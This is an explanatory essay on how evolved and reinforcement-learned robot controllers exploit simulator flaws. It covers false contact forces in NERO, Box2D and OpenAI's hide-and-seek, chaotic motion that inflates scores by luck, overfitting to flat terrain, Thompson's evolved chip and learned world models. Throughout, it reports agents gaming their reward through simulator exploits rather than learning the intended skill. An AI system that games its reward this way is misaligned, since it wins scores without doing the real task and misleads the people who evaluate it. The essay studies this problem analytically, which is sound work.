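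In the video game NERO, released in 2005, robots evolved while people played. Players could put up walls to teach their robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls instead. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine but don't describe it. Judging by the robots' behaviour, the bug was probably in contact handling, since a vertical wall shouldn't hold up a wiggling robot. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots went around the walls.

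In 2019, Code Bullet, who makes programming videos, evolved two-legged walkers in the two-dimensional physics engine Box2D. One hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of cases that accompanies the article by Krakovna and colleagues, describes one leg clipping into the other and producing "phantom forces". The engine may have kept trying to separate the overlapping legs while the joints and muscles held them together, which would have pushed the walker continuously.

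False forces can also arise away from the floor, so a check that measures only how far the feet sink into the ground would miss both Sims's jumpers and Code Bullet's walker.

### Exploits found by reinforcement learning

Controllers can also come to exploit false contact forces without evolution. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, and false contact forces can raise that reward. The cartwheeling half-cheetahs were trained this way.

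In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. *Specification Gaming Examples* records four tricks that the agents learned, under the general heading of exploiting the physics simulator:

- Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards.
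- Seekers climbed onto a box, grabbed it and "surfed" it to where a hider was.
- In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

Only box surfing is clearly a contact exploit. It worked because the agents moved by applying forces to themselves. A real person standing on a box has to push against the box to move, so they can't drag it along by holding on to it. The agents ran endlessly when there was no explicit penalty for leaving the play area, which suggests a problem with the reward rather than the physics. The launch from the ramp is harder to classify, because a ramp can send a real runner upwards too. Deciding whether the height was impossible would require measuring the energy before and after the launch.

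This uncertainty was still a problem in 2026. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots, each with 29 motors, to play tag in a version of MuJoCo. The pursuer won by coming within half a metre of the evader horizontally, and a robot that fell or left the arena received a penalty. The controller learned to lunge, dodge and dive by playing against a changing league of its earlier versions for more than 40,000 rounds.

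It also moved strangely much of the time. The reward did not favour natural movement, and Hogg and colleagues write that some of the odd motions may be effective exploits of the contact model rather than poor play. They say they have not yet separated the two.

Their main measure of progress is an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players, computed from games against the controller's own earlier versions. It also can't distinguish between a dodge that uses a false push from the floor and one that would work on a real robot, because both win rating points in the same way.

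The rules of the game could also explain some of the dives. A tag ends the round immediately, so a pursuer that throws itself forward and gets close enough before it counts as fallen never has to land. In that case the physics could be correct, and the problem would be in the reward. Hogg and colleagues trained with one random seed, on flat ground, and have not tried the controller on a physical robot.

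## Chaotic motion and scores won by luck

A controller can get a misleading score even when the simulator computes every force accurately. The motion of a legged or tumbling body is sometimes chaotic, meaning tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If each controller gets one trial from one exact starting state, some will score well only because they were lucky in that trial.

### How small differences grow

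Impacts are a large part of the reason. Suppose a small ball bounces off a rounded stone with a radius of 10 cm. If the ball lands 1 mm to one side, it meets a surface tilted by an extra 0.01 radians, and its path turns by 0.02 radians. After a metre of flight, the ball is about 2 cm off its original path. A second such bounce would increase the difference to roughly 40 cm. A walking body has rounded feet and several corners that can touch the ground, so a small difference can also change which part lands first.

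Poor balance magnifies differences between impacts. If a metre-long rod standing on end starts to tip, its tilt grows about 46-fold in the first second, as long as the angle stays small.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast such differences grow. If two copies of a body start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, their separation after time *t* is roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>.

With λ = 5 per second, a difference of one micrometre grows 100,000-fold, to 10 cm, in ln(100,000)/5 ≈ 2.3 seconds. Placing the body a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only 1.4 seconds. Even a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ metres would reach 10 cm in about 7 seconds, within a ten-second trial.

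The formula stops applying once the two copies are as far apart as their movements allow. A positive exponent alone doesn't make a system chaotic, since the tipping rod has one and just falls over. A body has as many exponents as its state has dimensions, which is 18 for a flat two-legged walker. In chaotic motion, the largest exponent is positive but their sum is negative. Nearby states then spread apart in at least one direction but stay within a limited region, so the body keeps moving in a broadly similar way while its exact path becomes unpredictable.

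### Exponents of trained controllers

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for simulated bodies whose controllers had learned by trial and error. They trained three controllers for each combination of seven tasks and three learning algorithms. From each of 20 starting states, they followed tiny changes in every dimension of the state for 1,000 control steps. They rescaled the changes every ten steps to keep them small, and averaged the logarithm of their growth.

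All three algorithms produced chaotic motion in the four harder tasks, which used a two-legged walker and the half-cheetah. Two of the algorithms produced stable motion in the simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The largest exponent was zero in every task without a controller. That result is weak evidence about uncontrolled falls, because a walker without motor commands presumably collapses and then lies still for most of the trial.

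For controllers trained with Dreamer V3, one of the three algorithms, the walker's largest exponent averaged 0.161 for walking, 0.135 for running and, surprisingly, 0.169 for standing. The half-cheetah's was 0.034. These figures appear to be per control step. At 0.161, a difference grows by 17% per step and 10,000-fold in 57 steps. The walker's control step in these tasks is usually 0.025 seconds, which would make the exponent about 6.4 per second, slightly higher than in the example above.

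Young and Pugeault tilted a walker's torso by no more than 0.0005 degrees at the start. Neither the controller nor the simulator had any randomness, but the motions separated after about 50 steps and the total scores varied substantially.

*Enhancing Robotic System Robustness via Lyapunov Exponent-Based Optimization* (2024) proposes designing a robot's body and controller together to lower the sum of the system's Lyapunov exponents. The sum is an imperfect target because a system with a positive exponent can be chaotic even when the sum is negative.

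### Why a rerun may not help

Rerunning a winning controller from the same starting state on a deterministic simulator cannot show whether its high score came from luck or skill. The controller follows exactly the same trajectory each time, so a lucky tumble always earns the same score.

But not every simulator is deterministic. Many robotics researchers now run thousands of simulations in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs), which may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Because computers round each sum, a different order can change the last digits of the result. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in seven simulators. In each one, a steel ball rolled down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes, each 2 cm wide. They ran 16 identical copies at a time and repeated this ten times, with fixed random seeds and no deliberate variation.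 The table gives the average distance each cube would have to move to turn one outcome into another.

| Simulator | Between copies in one run (cm) | Between runs (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis, MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 | 0.00 |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 | 0.00 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 | 2.15 |
| Madrona | 32.53 | 11.47 |

Madrona's figures are so large partly because its cubes kept sliding across the floor. In Genesis and MJX, a rerun would not show whether a score was due to luck. Results from Isaac Lab and ManiSkill are easier to misread, because identical copies of the world had different outcomes but the overall pattern was the same in every run. A controller's luck there could depend on which copy it was given, and repeating the whole experiment could reproduce that luck.

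Perfect repeatability isn't a sign of realism either. Zhang and colleagues also ran 16 physical trials and compared them with the simulations. ManiSkill, whose copies gave different results, came closest to the real cubes, at 2.52 cm, while the perfectly repeatable MJX was 3.97 cm away. A simulator that produces the same outcome 16 times can't match real outcomes that vary. All of these results come from one computer and one contact-heavy task, so other hardware or software versions could give different figures.

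### Chaos from physics and chaos from the solver

Rounding errors start a divergence in a GPU simulator, but something else has to magnify them. *PhysLDM* (2026), which is mainly about a neural network that predicts how soft objects move, separates the two effects by dropping a soft tennis racket five times in a conventional GPU simulator with identical inputs. The runs differed by at most 0.02 mm after one time step, and the rackets' centres of mass were still within 1 mm of each other just before they hit the ground. After the impact, the rackets settled into visibly different poses, with a median difference of 21% of the racket's size and a maximum of 51%.

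The researchers then rotated the racket at the start by amounts from 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> radians. Larger rotations didn't produce larger final differences. Even the smallest changed which resting pose the racket ended up in, so the sensitivity didn't depend on the GPU's particular rounding errors.

Most objects were much more predictable. When the researchers ran 300 different drops twice each, the median difference at the end was 1 mm. The difference exceeded 1% of the object's size in 71 cases (24%) and 10% in only 4. But these were passive objects filmed for about a second, whereas a walking robot hits the ground many times in a trial.

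A real racket would probably also be sensitive to how it lands. If the chaos is physically real, a lucky trajectory could happen on the robot, but not reliably. The problem is then that testing from a single starting state is too narrow. But a solver can also create sensitivity that no real body would have, and a score that depends on it is a simulator exploit.

For example, if the block that hit a spring-like floor in the previous section is 5 mm deep when the simulator detects the contact, the false energy sends it 18 cm high. At 6 mm, it rises 23 cm. The depth depends on the starting height, so a 1 mm difference in starting height can become a difference of more than 5 cm in the rebound. In a real lossless bounce, the difference would stay 1 mm. With a time step of 0.001 seconds instead of 0.01, the false energy could never add more than about half a centimetre of height.

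Explicit Euler can produce a positive exponent λ even without contact. Two copies of a frictionless swinging part should stay equally far apart on average, but Euler's method makes both the swings and the difference between them grow. For a part that swings at 10 rad/s, simulated with a 0.01-second step, λ is 0.5 per second instead of the correct value of zero.

Shrinking the time step helps to show whether chaos comes from the solver or from the equations it approximates. The Lyapunov exponent falls towards zero in the first case and settles at a positive value in the second. Even in the second case, the real robot may not be chaotic, because the equations may include an unrealistic contact model.

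Real instability can also make ordinary simulator errors matter more. *Crossing the Reality Gap* gives this as one reason its four-legged robot performed much worse in reality than in simulation. It argues that gaits that are often off balance are harder to simulate than steadier ones because they are more sensitive to small inaccuracies.

### Ragged score landscapes

Changing a controller slightly has much the same effect as moving the body's starting position. The body takes a slightly different first step, and the difference grows. If the motion is chaotic, a graph of score against the controller's parameters can be extremely jagged.

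Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, worked out when this happens in reinforcement learning. There, the reward at step *t* usually counts for γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its full value, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly less than 1. A small difference grows like *e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>, so its effect on the discounted score changes like (γ*e*<sup>λ</sup>)<sup>*t*</sup>. If λ is less than −ln γ, the effect dies away and small parameter changes have small effects. If λ is greater, the landscape can be fractal, meaning that it stays jagged however far one zooms in. Wang and colleagues proved that the difference in score *J* between two nearby settings θ and θ′ is then at most

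|*J*(θ′) − *J*(θ)| ≤ *C*|θ′ − θ|<sup>α</sup>, with α = −ln γ/λ,

where *C* is a constant. For a common discount factor of 0.99 and the walking exponent of 0.161, α is about 0.06. Making the parameter change a million times smaller would lower this limit by only 58%. The formula gives a worst case, and the real landscape can be smoother. If every motion earned the same reward, for instance, the landscape would be flat.

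Wang and colleagues also examined real examples, using neural networks with random parameters. They estimated α by measuring how quickly the spread in scores shrank as they varied the parameters by smaller amounts. A single pendulum had a smooth landscape. An acrobot, a two-part pendulum known for chaotic motion, had an α of about 0.43 with γ = 0.9, and its landscape was jagged even at parameter steps of 10<sup>−7</sup>. The landscape of a one-legged hopper was almost straight with γ = 0.8 but completely irregular with γ = 0.99.

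A landscape can be strictly fractal only if the trial never ends. Wang and colleagues point out that the score is smooth if the trial has a finite length and the dynamics are differentiable. Evolutionary trials are finite, but hard contacts aren't differentiable, and even a smooth score can rise and fall many times over the distance of a single small mutation.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) reports more reassuring results from comparing two ways of making a simulated humanoid walk. Longer trials made the problem harder when the search chose a whole sequence of movements in advance, but the landscape stayed essentially the same when the search trained a neural network that responded to the body's state. Feedback can correct a small slip before it grows, so there is good reason to expect less trouble from closed-loop controllers than from open-loop ones. But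 Young and Pugeault's chaotic walkers also used feedback, so feedback doesn't always prevent chaos. Plots of the overall landscape might also miss irregularities at the tiny scales that Wang and colleagues studied.

### How much of the winner's score is luck

A jagged landscape gives a search many chances to find an unusually high point. To see how much this can inflate a score, treat each score as the sum of two parts:

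score = true quality + luck.

A controller's true quality is its average score over many slightly different starts, and its luck in one trial is how far that trial's score is from the average. Suppose that 30,000 controllers are equally good and that their luck follows independent normal distributions. The chance of a score more than 4 standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 31,600, so the best of the 30,000 will typically be about that far above the mean. If every controller covers 5 m on average and the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the winner will cover about 7 m in its trial, but its expected distance from a slightly different start is still 5 m.

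A population of 300 produces 30,000 scores over 100 generations, so this is a realistic number of chances. Averaging 16 trials from slightly different starts divides the standard deviation by √16 = 4 and so cuts the inflation from 2 m to 0.5 m.

If true quality varies between controllers, averaging also helps the search pick better ones. The next table assumes that quality and single-trial luck vary equally, and shows the winner's true quality in standard deviations of quality above the population mean.

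| Search | Winner's score | True quality | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 controllers, 1 trial each | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 30,000 controllers, 16 trials each | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| 1,875 controllers, 16 trials each | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The last search uses as many trials as the first. Its winner has a much lower score but is actually the better controller.

Real searches don't fit these assumptions exactly. Related controllers often move alike, so 30,000 scores contain fewer than 30,000 independent draws. The effect is modest, since even the best of 1,000 independent draws is about 3 standard deviations above the mean. The 16 trials may not be independent either. If a perturbation takes two seconds to have a visible effect, all the trials share the same first two seconds. With a correlation of 0.5 between trials, averaging 16 of them would reduce the inflation by only 27%.

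The effect of luck on scores may also not follow a normal distribution. A good walker can't do much better than usual, but it can lose most of its score by falling. If it falls in one trial out of ten and scores nothing in that trial, a successful trial overstates its average by only 11%. A tumbling body can occasionally bounce a long way, so one lucky trial can overstate its average by much more.

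Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that some of this inflation doesn't depend on any particular distribution. They considered a search that tests controllers in *n* simulated worlds, chosen at random, with different masses, friction and other properties. If *J*(θ) is a controller's average score over all possible worlds and *Ĵ*<sub>*n*</sub>(θ) is its average over the *n* sampled ones, the simulation optimisation bias is

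E[max *Ĵ*<sub>*n*</sub>(θ)] − max *J*(θ) ≥ 0,

where E means the average over all the samples that the search might have drawn. The bias can't be negative, because in any sample the apparent winner scores at least as well as the truly best controller, whose sample score is correct on average. Muratore and colleagues also proved that the expected bias never increases as *n* grows.

Their worked example is a catapult that might be on Mars or Venus. The person in it can only adjust the spring and wants the lowest possible flight. With 30 sampled worlds, the setting that did best in the sample appeared to give a flight about 0.9 m lower, on average, than the truly best setting could achieve.

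Muratore and colleagues also trained controllers in a simulator with one fixed set of physical properties and tested them on real devices. The controllers had solved their tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they failed every trial of balancing a pole on a cart and all but two trials of balancing a ball on a plate. Inaccurate values for friction or delays could explain much of this, so the failures alone don't measure the bias.

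### Whether offspring inherit the luck

The strongest reason to doubt that lucky controllers take over is that their offspring don't inherit luck as they inherit skill. If small differences grow at a rate of λ = 5 per second, a mutation that moves a foot by 1 mm leads to a 10 cm difference in less than a second. The offspring of a lucky tumbler therefore follow a different trajectory, and their scores fall back towards the parent's true quality. If luck and quality contribute equally to the variation in scores, only about half of a selected parent's apparent advantage can pass to its offspring. A steady controller passes on much more of its advantage, so over many generations selection could favour steadiness, even if the fitness function doesn't reward it directly.

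This works only if equally good controllers differ in how well they tolerate small changes. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, found that they do. They took 600 controllers from different stages of training with three reinforcement learning algorithms. They made 1,000 variants of each controller, each by a single training update, and tested them all from the same starting state. Controllers with similar average scores had very different spreads of scores across their variants. For many, up to roughly 10% of the updates led to unexpectedly poor scores. A failing variant usually moved just like a successful one until a sudden misstep. Rahn and colleagues could also make some unsteady controllers steadier while keeping their scores comparable.

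More recent results suggest that scores are easier to steady for some bodies than for others. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, changed a standard learning algorithm to penalise situations where it predicted extreme outcomes. This reduced the standard deviation of scores after small updates from 799 to 196 for a two-legged walker and from 234 to 58 for a hopper, with comparable performance. For the half-cheetah, the standard deviation rose from 265 to 413.

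These experiments support the objection's main premise, that a search can find steadier controllers without giving up much performance, although training updates aren't mutations. They also suggest that ordinary training doesn't reliably find such controllers, since all of Rahn and colleagues' fragile controllers came from popular algorithms.

An evolutionary experiment supports the same conclusion. Gomez and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Transfer of Neuroevolved Controllers in Unstable Domains*, evolved neural networks to balance two poles on a cart in an approximate simulator, always starting from the same position. A successful network had to keep the poles up for 100,000 steps, or about 33 minutes. They then moved the networks to a more exact simulation, which stood in for the real cart. Every network evolved without added noise failed within 50 steps, or one second. Mutation and selection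 had evidently not made these networks robust. However, the new simulation had different dynamics, which is a harder test than a slightly different start, and a search that stops at the first success leaves little time for families of steadier networks to take over.

Lucky controllers can also survive without passing on their luck to mutated offspring. Many evolutionary algorithms, including Taylor and Massey's, copy their best candidates unchanged into the next generation. If the simulator is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, a lucky copy gets the same score every time and can stay at the top indefinitely. It may hold back the search, because a better controller with ordinary luck has to beat the inflated score. Some mutated offspring will also keep the lucky trajectory, because their mutations affect parts of the controller that don't influence its motion.

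When motion is only weakly chaotic, offspring can inherit some of a parent's luck. With λ = 1 per second, a 1 mm difference takes 4.6 seconds to grow to 10 cm. If a creature gets a lucky bounce in the first two seconds, most offspring with small mutations will repeat it. The inheritance objection is therefore most convincing when motion is strongly chaotic and trials are long.

It also doesn't apply to the final choice of a winner. The best candidate in the last generation doesn't have to produce offspring, so its score hasn't been tested against small changes. Researchers who choose the winner by a single score may pick a candidate that scored well by luck, unless they first retest the leading candidates from slightly different starting states.

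## Controllers fitted to one terrain

Retesting a controller from slightly different starting positions can show that its score was lucky. But if every test uses the same flat floor, retesting won't show that the controller needs a flat floor. Such a controller can score well every time, even in a simulator with accurate physics, and still trip over the first bump it meets.

### What a flat floor leaves out

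On a perfectly flat, uniform floor, several useful abilities make no difference to the score, so selection doesn't build them.

Foot clearance is the easiest example to quantify. Suppose a walking robot lifts its feet 5 mm. This is enough on a flat floor, and it probably scores better than a 30 mm lift, which takes more time and energy. On uneven ground, suppose one step in 20 meets a bump higher than 5 mm, and any such bump ends the walk. The robot's chance of finishing a 40-step trial is then 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If a 30 mm lift reduces trips to one step in 1,000, the chance rises to 96%. A mutation that lifts the feet higher is therefore very valuable on uneven ground, even though it is probably slightly harmful on a flat floor.

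When a robot walks steadily on a flat floor, each foot touches down at the same point in every stride, so a contact sensor gives the controller little information beyond what a clock would provide.

Recovery from a stumble affects the score only if the robot stumbles. If it never does, a mutation that destroys the recovery reflex does not lower the score, so a population that has the reflex can lose it.

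### Why an open-loop rhythm comes first

Evolution often starts with a fixed rhythm because a rhythm is easy to build. Sanders saw this in experiments with a two-dimensional worm made of two rows of 15 point masses joined by springs. The controllers were networks that could include sensors, simple arithmetic units and wave generators, which produce a regular oscillation. When wave generators were available, ordinary selection always produced an open-loop worm, although Sanders had expected worms with sensors to have an advantage.

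To get an open-loop movement, the algorithm only has to connect a wave generator to one muscle. The muscle then lengthens and shortens regularly, which usually pushes the worm a little to the left or right. The commonest sensor-based movement needs a more specific arrangement:

1. A contact sensor detects that one part of the worm is touching the ground.
2. The sensor's signal makes a muscle contract.
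3. The contraction lifts that part off the ground, so the signal changes and the muscle relaxes.
4. The part comes down again, and the cycle repeats.

If the contraction isn't strong enough to lift the sensor clear, the worm stops moving.

Sanders compared runs without sensors to runs without wave generators. The best open-loop worms in the first generation had a fitness of at least 0.017, while the best closed-loop ones were close to zero. Good worms eventually reached 8 to 11, but only the top 20% of each generation survived, so this small early lead was enough to fill the population with wave generators. Without wave generators, closed-loop worms evolved in about as many generations as open-loop ones and became about as fit.

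An open-loop rhythm works poorly when the ground changes the timing of a step. If a foot coming down at 0.2 m/s lands on a 2 cm bump, it touches the ground a tenth of a second early. The controller doesn't detect this, so the leg keeps pushing down and tilts the body. The next leg then moves on schedule even though the body is tilted.

The effect of a disturbance depends on the body. A worm lying on the ground can settle back into its rhythm, while a tall walker may still be tilted when it takes its next step and fall. Sanders cites earlier work by Ngo and Marks, who mostly got open-loop controllers for two-dimensional stick figures but couldn't get robust ones for a three-dimensional two-legged walker. Sensor-based controllers did work for that walker.

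Open-loop control makes some controllers fragile, but it doesn't reliably predict fragility. One of Sanders's two-legged creatures evolved an open-loop hop that coped with considerable variation in the ground. One worm's controller had a second wave generator that slowly changed the frequency of the main one, which helped the worm cross a wide range of terrain without sensing it. Sensors don't guarantee robustness either, since the contact-sensor cycle above stops as soon as one lift fails.

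### Worms on flat and varied ground

Sanders also tested directly whether the training ground matters. One set of worms evolved on flat ground and the other on randomly generated ground with heights of up to 2 units and gradients of up to 0.5. The worms were about 14 units long. Each set came from ten runs with a population of 300, and Sanders compared the best worms after 100 generations. Fitness was mainly the average speed of the worm's centre of mass, with a small bonus for using its muscles efficiently.

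On the varied ground, all 300 candidates in a generation faced the same random terrain, and each generation got a new one. Sharing the terrain meant that no candidate could beat its rivals by drawing an easier course, and changing it kept families of worms from adapting to one set of bumps over many generations. Researchers now vary training terrain on a much larger scale.

Sanders then tested the winners on both kinds of ground.

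| Evolved on | Tested on | Median fitness | Mean fitness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | Flat ground | 8.28 | 9.74 | 5.14 |
| Flat ground | Varied ground | 4.24 | 4.35 | 2.18 |
| Varied ground | Flat ground | 9.70 | 8.32 | 3.39 |
| Varied ground | Varied ground | 9.01 | 7.80 | 3.31 |

The median fitness of the worms evolved on flat ground fell by about half on varied ground. The other group's median was only 7% lower on varied ground than on flat ground, so the drop wasn't just because varied ground is harder.

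Worms evolved on flat ground typically "skated", with the body held very low or lying entirely on the surface. Those evolved on varied ground held themselves higher, usually in one or more arches. This fits the argument about foot clearance, because an arch can pass over a bump that would block a skating worm. Sensing probably doesn't explain the difference, because both groups had open-loop controllers.

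Each group had only ten runs, and the results varied a lot. On varied ground, the group means differ by 3.5, nearly three times the standard error of about 1.25, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference on flat ground is much weaker. The worms evolved on varied ground had a higher median there but a lower mean, and the difference in means (1.4) is smaller than its standard error (about 2).

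Sanders preferred the medians because the flat-ground group seemed to contain an outlier, and concluded that varied ground produced better worms for both tests. Medians are a reasonable way to describe a typical run, but an unusually fast worm evolved on flat ground is what one would expect if specialisation sometimes helps, so the outlier shouldn't simply be discounted.

Triebold and Yaman (2023), in *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, later varied the simulated body instead of the ground during evolution, for instance by changing the length and width of a walker's legs. The resulting controllers did better on average across many bodies than controllers evolved for one body, but versatility did have a drawback here, since they did worse than a specialist on the specialist's own body.

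Sanders attributes the higher medians more to the evolutionary search than to the ground itself. An evolutionary algorithm can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change to the controller makes it worse although much better controllers exist elsewhere. According to Sanders, poor worms tended to rely on a few springs, so bumps near those springs could stop them. When a new terrain stopped the dominant kind of worm early in its trial, other kinds had a chance to reproduce.

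This could explain why typical worms from varied ground were faster even on the flat. The effect was only partial, because some runs on varied ground still got stuck at low fitness. It also doesn't explain why the flat-ground worms lost half their fitness when the ground changed, which the skating gait seems to explain better.

### Quadrupeds on a slippery slope

Flat ground can also make very different controllers look equally good. Valsalam (2010), in *Utilizing Symmetry in Evolutionary Design*, evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot, using a small neural network for each leg. The experiment compared four ways of deciding which legs should share a network and which connections between them should be the same. Two methods kept a symmetry that a person had chosen. A third changed the symmetry at random during evolution, and the fourth, ENSO, broke it in the smallest possible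 steps. Each method had ten runs with a population of 200.

On flat ground, the distances the robots travelled did not differ significantly. The random method often produced stumbling gaits with poorly coordinated legs, but distance alone didn't distinguish these from smooth gaits.

Valsalam then evolved new controllers on ground that sloped sideways at 20 degrees. The robot had to walk across the slope without drifting up or down, and its fitness was the distance it moved forwards minus the distance it moved sideways. This time, ENSO's controllers did significantly better than the random method's, which did better than those with one of the hand-chosen symmetries.

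A typical ENSO robot kept two or three legs nearly still to support itself and stay pointed forwards, while the others swung in full circles to push it along. The hand-chosen symmetries gave all four legs the same network, which makes sense on flat ground but less so on a slope, where gravity pulls the robot to one side.

In a final test, Valsalam reduced the friction by 25% without evolving the controllers further. ENSO's robots still walked nearly straight across, slipping only a little. Robots from the other three methods often flipped over or moved downhill. Valsalam and Miikkulainen's *Evolving Controller Symmetry for Multilegged Robots* describes the same outcomes alongside videos of the four methods.

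The friction test shows that a controller can depend on the amount of grip as well as the shape of the ground. All the robots in it had evolved on the slope, so it doesn't show how a robot evolved on flat ground would cope with a slope. Valsalam describes what the robots did but gives no success rates. ENSO's robots were already better on the original slope, so they may have had more margin for error because they were better walkers, rather than because they were less closely fitted to one level of friction.

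### Terrain and body plan

When the body evolves along with the controller, the ground can influence the body too. In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024) evolved two-dimensional robots built from triangles of springs. Each run had a population of 10,000 and tried about 10 million designs over 1,000 generations. For each new body, a separate learning process adjusted the controller 35 times, and the robot's score was the distance it then travelled in four seconds.

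Seven runs used flat ground, while three used rugged ground that sloped up, sloped down or stayed level overall. Robots often evolved two legs on the rugged ground and three or four legs on flat ground.

The experiment doesn't establish that two legs are better for rough ground, because it changed the friction as well as the terrain. On flat ground, the simulator stopped a foot completely wherever it touched. Strgar and colleagues note that this rule would have let robots move across walls and ceilings like geckos, so they used a more realistic friction model for the rugged terrains. The bodies may therefore have adapted to the friction, the bumps or both. Each rugged terrain also had only one run.

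Evolving on rugged ground doesn't make a robot versatile either. The terrain stayed the same throughout each run, and the rugged terrains were only about 1.25 metres long. A robot could adapt to those particular bumps, just as a skating worm adapts to flat ground. Sanders's worms, by contrast, met new bumps in every generation. Strgar and colleagues didn't test their robots on each other's terrains, so they can't say how specialised the robots were. They list the unchanging environment as a limitation and say that the runs seemed to be converging on highly specialised bodies.

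### A turning bias that mattered only in 3D

A simulator can also leave out the conditions that would expose a flaw in a controller. In *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) studied two small wheeled robots that had to find food and could signal to each other. Their controllers had evolved separately. The study used two simulators, one a two-dimensional grid with no real physics and the other three-dimensional, with friction, collisions and inertia.

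Robot B's controller was biased towards turning right. The bias made no measurable difference in 2D, where both robots succeeded nearly every time and rarely got stuck. Montes-Gonzalez associates the same bias in 3D with long spells of turning one way and prolonged stalling. The results probably differ because an inefficient turn has little effect on a grid, while a robot with a real body can end up pressed against an obstacle or its partner.

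However, the evidence that the bias caused the failures is thin. The comparison of turning behaviour used one set of controllers per simulator, and the 3D controllers had evolved for another 150 generations in 3D, so they weren't the same controllers run in a different simulator. Montes-Gonzalez also writes that the bias lowered the robot's success rate, but the biased robot, B, succeeded in 71% of 500 trials, against 50% for A. B might have done even better without the bias, but some other difference between the robots must have had a larger effect.

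To see how common the bias was, Montes-Gonzalez compared the two robots' controllers in eight independent runs. In one part of the network, the weights for turning right were on average 1.33 times as large in B as in A. Half of these runs used the 3D simulator, so it isn't clear that evolving with friction and collisions would have removed the bias.

Some of the apparent failures in 3D were due to slowness. When Montes-Gonzalez extended the trials from about 8 to 25 simulated seconds, without retraining, A's success rate rose from 16% to 53% and B's from 21% to 73%, and neither rate had levelled off. The rule for deciding when a robot had stalled also came unchanged from the 2D simulator, and Montes-Gonzalez suggests it may have increased the number of stalls recorded in 3D.

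### A circuit fitted to real hardware

Thompson's chip experiment showed that evolving on real hardware doesn't prevent narrow fitting, although people often describe the resulting circuit as more fragile than it was.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a 10-by-10 corner of a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to give one steady output for a 1 kHz signal and another for a 10 kHz signal. It had no clock or external timing components. Each of its cells responded within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the signals. The evolutionary algorithm tested 50 circuits per generation on the chip, at about five seconds each, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

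The finished circuit used only 32 cells. Some seemed unconnected to the rest but may have influenced them through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Human designers normally avoid such effects, but the algorithm selected circuits only by their output, so it could use any property of the silicon that helped.

Temperature mattered because the circuit's timing depended entirely on the electrical behaviour of its own parts, which changes as they warm up. During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 ± 5 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43 °C the output for the 10 kHz signal briefly flicked to the wrong value, and at 23.5 °C the same thing happened with the 1 kHz signal. Thompson thought no one could reasonably expect more of a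 circuit that had not been exposed to those temperatures during evolution.

Thompson didn't try a second chip in this experiment, although the circuit is also famous for working on only one. He moved the final population to a different area of the same chip, where the fitness of the best circuit dropped by about 7%, so that circuit was fitted to its original area. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new area, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered perfect performance.

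*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) provides better evidence that evolved circuits can depend on a particular chip. It describes circuits evolved on similar hardware to switch their output on and off at a chosen frequency. The frequency they produced depended on the temperature and the individual chip.

Thompson proposed scoring every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, run at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer than before. Thompson didn't expect this to guarantee success, since no set of ten chips can cover every combination of conditions.

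## Exploiting a simulator learned from data

A simulator can be fitted too narrowly, just as a controller can. A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of a robot or a game to predict what happens next. Its errors depend on what the recordings contain, rather than on a hand-written integrator or contact model, and a controller can score well by reaching situations the recordings don't cover.

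### How a network replaces the physics

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, built a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. It runs at the robot's control rate of 50 steps per second:

1. The network reads the last 32 steps of measurements and motor commands. The measurements include the body's speed and tilt and the angle, speed and torque of every joint.
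2. It predicts the next set of measurements, along with the robot's contacts.
3. The controller responds to the predicted measurements with a new command, just as it would respond to real sensors.
4. The program adds the prediction and the command to the history, and the network predicts again.

Researchers call such a run imagined. Li and colleagues used imagined runs of 100 steps, or two seconds, to train controllers by reinforcement learning.

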